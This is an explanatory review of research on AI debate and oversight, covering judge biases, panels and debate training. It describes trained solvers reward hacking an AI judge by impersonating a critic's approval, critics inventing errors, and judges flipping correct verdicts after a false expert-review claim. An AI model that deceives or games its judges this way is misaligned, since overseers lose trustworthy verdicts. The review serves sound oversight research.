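These results measure what a debater could gain by anticipating the judge's biases. They don't show that debaters would learn to do so, because the researchers told the models which style to use. Testing whether they would requires training debaters on a judge's verdicts, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does with an AI judge.

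The 64 rewritten debates were also not typical examples of their styles. The researchers regenerated each one until at least one of six AI judges moved towards the side using the style and none moved away. Ordinary jargon or padding would therefore probably gain a debater less than 8.6 points. But training also selects whatever sways the judge, with far more attempts, so a trained debater might gain more. Although the selection used only AI judges, the styles also shifted people's verdicts, which suggests that a debater trained by an AI judge could pick up habits that work on people too.

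## Judges with mistaken beliefs, alone and in panels

A debater gains from a false answer only if the judge still believes it when the debate ends. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens, sorting judges by whether they started out right or wrong.

### People who began with the wrong belief

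The questions covered ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. The false one was written to fit the false general belief. For aircraft, the true specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up.

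Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two specific statements in three short rounds, and the person chose again. In consultancy, the person could question the model, whose assigned statement was true in some sessions and false in others. The researchers collected judgments from 507 people across all their experiments. The table shows how many chose the true specific statement before and after.

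| Procedure | Began with the correct general belief | Began with the mistaken one | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 60% → 58% | 38% → 34% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Debate | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 73% → 71% | 31% → 48% | 50.6% → 58.4% |

In the debate condition, 19 of 92 people moved from the false statement to the true one and 4 moved the other way (p = 0.028). In consultancy, 16 of 80 improved and 18 got worse, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than in the debates.

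The case for debate is weaker than these gains suggest, because the people in the debate condition happened to start ten points below those in consultancy. Afterwards the two groups were nine points apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. After a debate, people who began with the mistaken belief still chose the false statement 56% of the time, so a debater who knew that a judge held such a belief would do slightly better arguing for the false answer.

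### AI judges with an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, which made more than 75,000 decisions. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so in some runs the researchers used the prompt to assign the judge a correct or mistaken general belief.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned the correct belief | Assigned the mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
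| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |

Only GPT-5.2's change in the first column is statistically significant. When assigned a belief, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards it after the debate, whether it was right or wrong. A policy with access to GPT-5.2's mistaken belief could have predicted the false verdict 83% of the time before the debate and 94% after it.

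Three small open-weight judges with no assigned belief all became less accurate, and one, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. The order of the arguments explains much of this. Gemma chose the true statement 68% of the time when that statement's defender came first and 27% when the defender came second.

Judges may not treat an assigned belief as they would a real one. The prompt told them to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, so a judge that kept the false belief may simply have been following instructions. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The models' training data probably included these facts, whereas most of the people hadn't come across them.

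### When more judges help

Suppose n judges each estimate a number. Each judge's error has variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation c. The variance of their average combines n individual variances with n(n − 1) terms for pairs of judges:

[n s² + n(n − 1)c s²] / n² = s²[c + (1 − c)/n].

With seven judges and c = 0, the variance is 0.14s², so the panel's typical error is 38% of a single judge's. With c = 0.6, the variance is 0.66s² and the typical error is still 81% of a single judge's, about what one and a half independent judges would give. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.6s².

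The formula in effect splits each judge's error into a part that all the judges share, with variance cs², and a part of their own. Averaging reduces only the second part. When c = 0.6, the shared part accounts for 60% of the variance in a single judge's error but 91% of the variance in the error of a panel of seven. The panel makes smaller errors, but a policy that has learned the shared part can predict nearly all the remaining error. The panel's judgments push the policy towards the shared mistake as strongly as one judge's would, and with less noise.

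Judges can share errors because of what they believe or how they react to an argument. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, persuasive styles moved verdicts by 8.6 points. Averaging a panel's verdicts would not remove that effect if the styles swayed most judges in the same direction.

Copies of the same AI model make especially poor panels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of a single Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 within panels of MiniMax. It also found that mixing model families did not by itself make the errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* calculates that treating the votes of its ten different judges as independent understates the variance of their average by a factor of about 2.85. Kohli found almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth, and no way of weighting the votes to recover the missing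 independence.

Even when judges vote independently, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge if each judge is usually wrong. If seven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time. If each is right only 44% of the time, like the people who began with a mistaken belief and then read a debate, the majority is right 37% of the time.

### Voting and discussion

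Carro and colleagues afterwards assembled 72 panels, each of three people who had separately judged the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both increases).

Most of that improvement came from the debates. In the experiments that supplied the panel members, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so voting added only a few points. Weighting votes by confidence got two more of the 72 panels right than a simple majority did. Panels in which most members had begun with the mistaken belief were right only 44% of the time, even with weighted votes.

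In a separate condition, people read the debate and then discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy didn't improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The AI panels had three or seven members, and the prompts gave a majority of one to either the correct or the mistaken belief. Voting produced no significant gain, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop occurred in panels with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

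In panels of three Claude copies, judges who were in the minority after the debate often changed their answer during discussion. Without a consensus requirement, 25% of them did, compared with 8% of majority judges. With the requirement, 54% of minority judges did, so requiring consensus works much like paying raters to agree.

The table shows how often minority judges changed their answer when no consensus was required.

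| Panel | Began correct and gave up the true answer | Began mistaken and adopted the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among the Claude copies, minority judges who began with the correct view were slightly more confident than those who began with the mistaken view, but gave in more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive when the judges are alike, which would count against the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weak, because the difference among the Claude copies is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

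The contrast with mixed panels is clearer, at least for panels of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58% to 64%, while panels of Claude copies fell from 51% to 48%. The mixed judges also had different demographic personas in their prompts, so either the models or the personas could explain the difference.

### A better-informed critic and a judge that checks

Carro and colleagues' debaters had to defend assigned sides, so a judge could learn nothing from which side a debater was on. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the second debater choose its side. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, in the role of critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison procedure, the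 solver argued without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem in both procedures.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column below shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked something out for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking, without → with a critic |
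|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who saw only the solution, and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

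The experiment can't show whether one of the conditions would be enough, because there were only five pairs and each had either both conditions or neither. The size of the gain also depends on the instructions, since a simpler prompt for the first pair's judge halved it to 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which judges approved incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw no further rounds gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

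In those three pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. A policy trained on these verdicts would therefore earn more reward mainly by predicting the critic's verdicts. When the critic erred, it mostly approved incorrect solutions, and a critic built from the same model as the solver probably shares some of its blind spots. Elasky and colleagues didn't train a policy, so they didn't test whether one would learn to exploit these errors.

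### Research that makes judges more confident in wrong answers

Judges who do check may look mainly for information that fits what they already believe, a form of *confirmation bias*. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the answers were usually right (75% were). They read each answer, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

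The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when the answers were wrong. Their final judgments were right 73% to 74% of the time, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. Several said they concluded that the model must be right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is some evidence for an answer, so a small rise in confidence would be reasonable, and confidence did rise less for wrong answers than for right ones. But a policy trained on verdicts from people who defer like this would be rewarded for almost any answer.

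Half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research, and did no better than the other half. Experts thought only 39% of its suggestions for the questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who could talk to a model answered factual questions better than people alone or the model alone. The people did best when they talked to the model least. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which improves accuracy without catching any of the model's errors. This strategy gives no useful oversight once the model can answer every question better than the person.

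AI judges can be just as deferential when they have tools for checking the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), four AI judges assessed whether other AI agents had completed tasks such as repairing software or moving a database. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers compared each judge's original verdict with the one it gave when a sentence in the prompt claimed that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Adding this sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully but still failed the agent.

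In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. These judges also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. That doesn't show that investigating made them more deferential, since a judge may investigate for longer because the evidence contradicts the expert. The two open-weight judges changed their verdicts less often when they investigated for longer. They were also more likely than the Claude judges to invent evidence or stop looking too soon.

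A policy in training could exploit such deference by claiming that somebody had already approved its work. The experiment gives only indirect evidence that this would succeed, because the researchers usually placed the false review in the judge's instructions. When they put it among the agent's own messages, it had about half as much effect. On four of the five sets of tasks, false reports of success also overturned fewer correct verdicts than false reports of failure, and a policy would normally want to report success.

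Warning the judge not to trust earlier reviews reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5% of correct verdicts. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the added sentence corrected, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues classified only about a third of those corrections as the result of better investigation, so some of the lost corrections were luck. They also wrote the warning knowing what kind of false claim to expect, so it would probably work less well against an unfamiliar one.

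### Debate rules that allow for the judge's errors

Neither training judges nor adding more of them removes every error. Irving's proposal for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a debate procedure that would remain safe despite such errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but nobody needs to know which ones.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions the debaters might put to a human judge. He can replace the judge's answer to any marked question with any answer he likes. If Alice and Bob both play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

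Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. Alice loses if her case depends on a single answer, but wins if eleven answers would each be enough to prove it. If Alice tries to exploit a mistake that Bob knows the judge will make, he can mark that question to overturn the judge's answer. But Bob can also overturn correct answers, so Alice loses with some true statements.

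That drawback could be very serious. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that the questions relevant to any one statement may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Out of a million questions, Bob could mark 10,000, perhaps including every one that bears on Alice's case.

The value of ε also depends on which questions it covers. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Developers could instead collect the questions that trained debaters ask and measure errors on those. They would then have to assume that people answer almost all of them correctly, even though these are the questions where a debater gains most from a mistake.

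Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so it would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether to reject each question as it arises. Developers would reset the copy each time so that its decisions couldn't depend on how the debate was going. They would also test it on sample questions to make sure it didn't reject too many. The copy would have to identify in advance which human errors might matter, which could be very hard. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited abilities, and Irving is unsure how much of it would hold with realistic ones.

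Irving wants the assumption about human error to be testable by experiment, but there is little research to build on so far. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how people make these judgments. Estimating ε is particularly hard where no answer key exists. Developers could pay teams of experts to spend much longer on a sample of questions and compare their answers with the judge's. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The margin for human error would then depend on how much the system can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong.

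## A mathematics model trained with and without an opposing critic

The debate experiments in the previous two sections used models that had already been trained. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems under an AI judge, first alone and then against a critic.

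### One model in both roles

The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and each has a known answer. The researchers trained the policy on half of the problems and tested it on the other half. The policy is in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was scoring a stronger one.

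The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- A lone *solver* writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- The solver writes a solution, a *critic* writes a short critique of it, and the judge reads both.
- A program compares the solver's final answer with the known one. This is RLVR, and it shows roughly how well the policy could do with perfect verdicts.

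The judge votes eight times on each solution. The solver's reward is the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is one minus that fraction. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The same policy plays both roles under different prompts. In either role, it can reason privately before it writes the text that the others see.

In the first two kinds of training, the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. This let them simulate a task without an answer key and still see when the judge was wrong.

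The judge has to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, so when it finds a faulty step, it may still have to solve the problem to determine whether the answer is wrong. The researchers point out that this is much harder than spotting an error and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

### Measuring how far the judge is fooled

If most answers are right, a judge can look fairly accurate by approving everything. The researchers therefore used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which takes account of all four possible outcomes:

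MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of correct answers the judge approves, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose a solver gets 70 out of 100 problems right both early and late in training, but learns to make its wrong answers more convincing.

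| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong answers approved | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The judge's accuracy in the second column is only two points higher than it would be if the judge approved everything, though it still looks respectable. The MCC shows that the verdicts have lost most of their correlation with the truth. The researchers treated a falling MCC during training as the sign of judge hacking.

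### What the lone solver learned

The lone solver's reward on the test problems kept rising. Its accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge's MCC declined steadily.

The solver had learned to write comments approving its own work in the voice of the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, took mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge never changed, so its replies changed entirely because of what the solver gave it to read.

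One late solution concerns a secretary whose boss delivers nine numbered letters during the day, in order, each on top of the pile. The secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of letters remaining from the first seven and answered 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is 704.

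Below its argument, the solver wrote an approving review under the name Bob, an explanation of why the judge would agree, and the words "Easy win". The judge approved the answer, although it had been instructed to ignore persuasive language. Its own summary put letter 9 last, while the solution had put it first, and the judge missed the contradiction.

This is more explicit than the tricks in earlier experiments, because the solver writes about what the judge will find convincing. But its prompt stated that the judge might be less capable than the solver and that an opponent called Bob would look for errors. Some early solutions may have mentioned the judge or Bob because of the prompt, and training would have made such remarks more common if they raised the score. The transcripts don't show that the solver planned to deceive anyone.

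The tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the policy rewarded for correct answers did much worse on the test problems, while the policy rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward on them. The researchers suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics.

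### Adding the critic

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Training | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Lone solver, AI judge | 72.6% |
| Solver with critic, AI judge | 74.7% |
| Solver, known answers | 77.3% |

The critic thus closed about 45% of the gap between the lone solver and the one trained on known answers. The practical benefit is probably larger than two points, because a developer without an answer key would see only the lone solver's rising reward. They couldn't tell when its accuracy had peaked and might well train far past that point.

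The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that training with a critic reaches the higher peak, but warn that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They had only three runs of the lone solver, four with a critic, and one with known answers.

The solver with a critic also learned more slowly. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, by three quarters. Only about half of the training went to the solver's role. Slower learning alone could delay judge hacking, and the researchers don't report results for a lone solver trained at the lower rate. However, when they pitted solvers and critics from different points in training against each other, neither role improved consistently after about 40% of the run. A solver that was only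 slower to discover tricks would probably have kept getting better at winning.

Solvers trained with a critic still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but they didn't learn to impersonate the critic, Bob, as the solver trained alone did. Faking Bob's approval is presumably less convincing when Bob's actual objection follows.

In one published transcript, the critique worked as intended. The solver had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and it based its answer on a borderline case that no three positive numbers can produce. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge checked the algebra at length and ruled against the solver. In another transcript, the solution was right, but the critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the case and rejected the claim.

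### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic's reward also depends on the judge's opinion, so it has the same incentive as the solver to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer texts. The solver's accuracy collapsed, since it can't learn from the verdicts when the critic wins whatever the solver writes.

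The researchers then limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at length. Training was stable under all three limits, though with 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated. The researchers think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit can also suppress good criticism.

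Instructions to be honest didn't have the same effect. One version of the critic's prompt contained instructions to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, while another contained instructions to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. After training, critics behaved the same under both prompts. They often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely by the end. They had learned to point out genuine gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of a problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real. The quibbles won some of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

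The team's post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argues that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle because developers would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic's job is to argue as forcefully as a highly motivated lawyer, whatever the merits of the case, so that only a very convincing solution survives. The team concedes that the actual critiques fell short of this ideal, since they contained many capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. It attributes the critic's advantage to moving second, which lets the critic tailor its attack to the solution, while the solver must write something that withstands any attack.

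### A weaker judge and dishonest prompts

To test whether a less capable judge would depend more on the debate, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The solver hacked this judge fastest when there was no critic. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal, where the solver answered the critic before the judge voted, slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with a critic and the normal judge. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

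The weakened judge with the rebuttal started with a lower MCC than the normal judge with only a critic, but its MCC fell at a similar rate. The researchers infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. This fits the finance model, where only the errors a policy can predict distort the policy's answers.

The arguments were often poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver's rebuttals used capital letters and attacked the critic. Still, the judge focused more on mathematical details when it had a rebuttal to read, and its verdicts improved.

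The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers and hide its mistakes. Early in training it obeyed, though it sometimes mentioned in front of the judge that it was supposed to be wrong. Its accuracy then climbed to about the same peak as under the normal prompt, with or without a critic. The researchers suggest that it was easier to win by solving a problem than by disguising an error. But a critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training. It had no incentive to stop, because it received the same reward for a successful bluff as for a valid objection. The researchers call these prompts a mild test, since a model whose dishonesty came from its training might not abandon it so readily.

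### Changes that didn't help

The researchers tried two ways to reduce hacking without a critic. In one, the judge was shown two solutions to the same problem and asked to pick the better one. The researchers hoped that comparison with a correct solution would make the faults in an incorrect one easier to detect. The solver hacked this judge faster than the judge that scored single solutions, because the comparing judge based its choices on something other than correctness.

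One likely reason is that in many pairs, both solutions are right or both are wrong. If each solution is right 70% of the time, independently of the other, this happens in 58% of pairs. The true share is probably higher, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In these pairs, the winner earns its reward for something other than a correct answer.

In the other attempt, the solver had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Its accuracy peaked lower than the ordinary lone solver's and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format diverted the solver's effort from the mathematics.

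Some early versions of debate also failed. They did no better than the lone solver when the judge could declare a draw, or when the critic was an outside model that didn't learn during training. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. A fixed critic will keep missing the same kinds of error, and a solver in training can learn what they are.

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a text generator together with an adversarial critic, on factual writing and programming. They found that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one. Their method reduces the verification needed but doesn't eliminate it, so their critic probably had less to gain from bluffing than DeepMind's did.

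### A critic that knows more than it can convey

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in training, possibly because the critic had reached the limit of what it could detect. To test this, the researchers froze the solver and trained the critic with the known answers, in two ways.

In the first, the critic earned reward for correctly stating whether a solution was right. It learned this reasonably well, even on test problems. In the second, it earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the policy evidently can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than it can learn to persuade the judge.

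The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tends to keep its first assessment. Either problem would limit what debate can achieve, however good the critic becomes. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that a critic's better knowledge helps only if the judge uses it properly. Ordinary debate training never rewards the critic for defending a correct solution, so the critic has no incentive to learn how.

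### A critic that turned the judge against correct answers

At about the same time, another team trained debaters on mathematics in much the same way. The team tested a lone solver, a solver followed by a critic, and a four-turn version in which the solver replied and the critic spoke again. Accuracy rose in all the runs, although the critic learned to exploit the judge.

With a weak judge, both forms of debate were more accurate than the lone solver and less accurate than training on known answers. The methods differed little when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

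In the four-turn debates, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. It often agreed with the solution in its first turn and then called it incorrect in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. The stronger judge's accuracy declined in the same way, but more gradually.

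Accuracy can still rise under such a judge because the training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of eight attempts are right, and the critic's attacks leave right answers with a 20% chance of approval and wrong ones with 5%. The average is 12.5%, so a right answer scores 7.5 points above average and a wrong one 7.5 points below. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, points out that in general the solver can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts remain informative on average. The kind of error also matters, because rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while approving a bad one, as DeepMind's judge did for the lone solver, teaches the policy to give more bad answers.

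| | DeepMind | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems | hard enough to leave room for improvement | easier, and mostly within the model's reach at the start |
| Length of a critique | up to 50, 100 or 150 words | up to 768 tokens |
| Last word | critic (solver in the rebuttal version) | critic |
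| Lone solver's accuracy | rose, then fell | rose |

Critique length probably explains much of the difference in the critics' behaviour, since DeepMind's critic also overwhelmed the judge when it had no word limit. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic usually had it too without overwhelming the judge. But the four-turn format also let the critic concede first and attack later. The other team suggests penalising a critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

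It is harder to say why accuracy kept rising in the other team's experiment but collapsed under DeepMind's unrestricted critic. The other team's runs lasted only around 100 steps, and its lone solver's accuracy hadn't begun to fall either, so all its runs may have ended before the worst of the hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests another explanation, which is that the other team used easier problems. That team's model could already solve and judge most of them, and the DeepMind researchers think this is why the team capped the length of the model's reasoning. The other team's evidence that debate improves accuracy is weak, because its accuracy results come from a single random seed and it put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the lone solver.

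### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training runs are expensive and depend on many settings, so Arcadia Alignment tested debate without training anything. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These texts number more than 50,000 per question and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was correct. Picking the highest-scoring of n solutions imitates a solver trained to win, and picking the most damaging of m critiques imitates a trained critic.

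Suppose there are two solutions, one right and one wrong but slickly written, with three critiques of each.

| | Judge's score without a critique | Scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Adding a critic makes the judge score the right solution above the wrong one instead of below it, whether the score is averaged over ordinary critiques or taken from the most damaging one. A stronger critic widens the gap between the two scores but doesn't change which solution the solver would learn to write.

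The experiment produced much the same pattern on 28 questions from competitive programming, visual puzzles and computer-checked proofs. Without a critic, selecting programs that the judge rated highly made them less accurate. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so optimising against a weak judge doesn't always do harm. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference. Rebuttals helped with programs and puzzles but did harm with proofs, where letting the solver think longer also worked better than debate.

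A follow-up analysis found that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's score over many critiques. Choosing the harshest critique added little, except perhaps in programming debates with rebuttals.

On some programming problems a stronger critic helped, usually by finding an input for which the solution fails. One problem concerns a walker who moves at random around a tree until every point has been visited. For a tree with only a centre and two neighbours, the solver's formula gives an average of 6 steps. A weak critic also calculated 6 and found no fault in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The strongest critic calculated 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero. The correct average is 5, so the formula is wrong, but so is the critic's calculation. Starting from the centre, the walker needs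 one step to reach the first neighbour, one to return, and on average three more to reach the second. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a false calculation, and selection for damaging critiques would favour that calculation just as it would a correct one.

Arcadia's finding that an untrained critic is enough seems to conflict with DeepMind's conclusion that the critic must learn alongside the solver. The difference may lie in how strongly the solver is optimized to win. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions can only find tricks that the model already produces fairly often, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare trick more common over many steps until it appears in almost every answer, as happened with impersonation when DeepMind trained a solver alone. Arcadia acknowledges that training the critic might start to matter only once the solver has learned to exploit an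 untrained one. Its sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit from that training.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to find the honest strategy that a debate procedure is designed to reward. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters in a form of debate where one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Honesty is in theory the best strategy in this game, but the trained models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information. The models may have been too small to play the honest strategy well, although Guan and Hou think the problem is more fundamental than model size.

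## Paying for information when no one has the answer key

Debate needs a judge who can recognise the better argument, and random checks need some answers that developers already know, but forecasters sometimes have neither. *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a tournament on whether nuclear war will destroy civilisation by 2100. A prize eighty years away is a weak incentive, and nobody could collect it if civilisation had ended. The organisers could instead isolate several teams, ask each to predict the other teams' guesses, and pay whoever comes closest to the average, as in Keynes's newspaper contest. If every team expects the others to work out the most accurate answer, it does best by doing the same.

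The post's most serious objection is that such a tournament penalizes teams for using information the others lack. Suppose one team overhears Vladimir Putin saying that he will start a nuclear war tomorrow. The other teams haven't heard him, so their guesses won't change, and the first team scores best by ignoring what it heard. In a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, the team could profit from the news. Teams might also all settle on a round number that has nothing to do with the question. The post suggests preventing this by including the guess of an expert who isn't competing.

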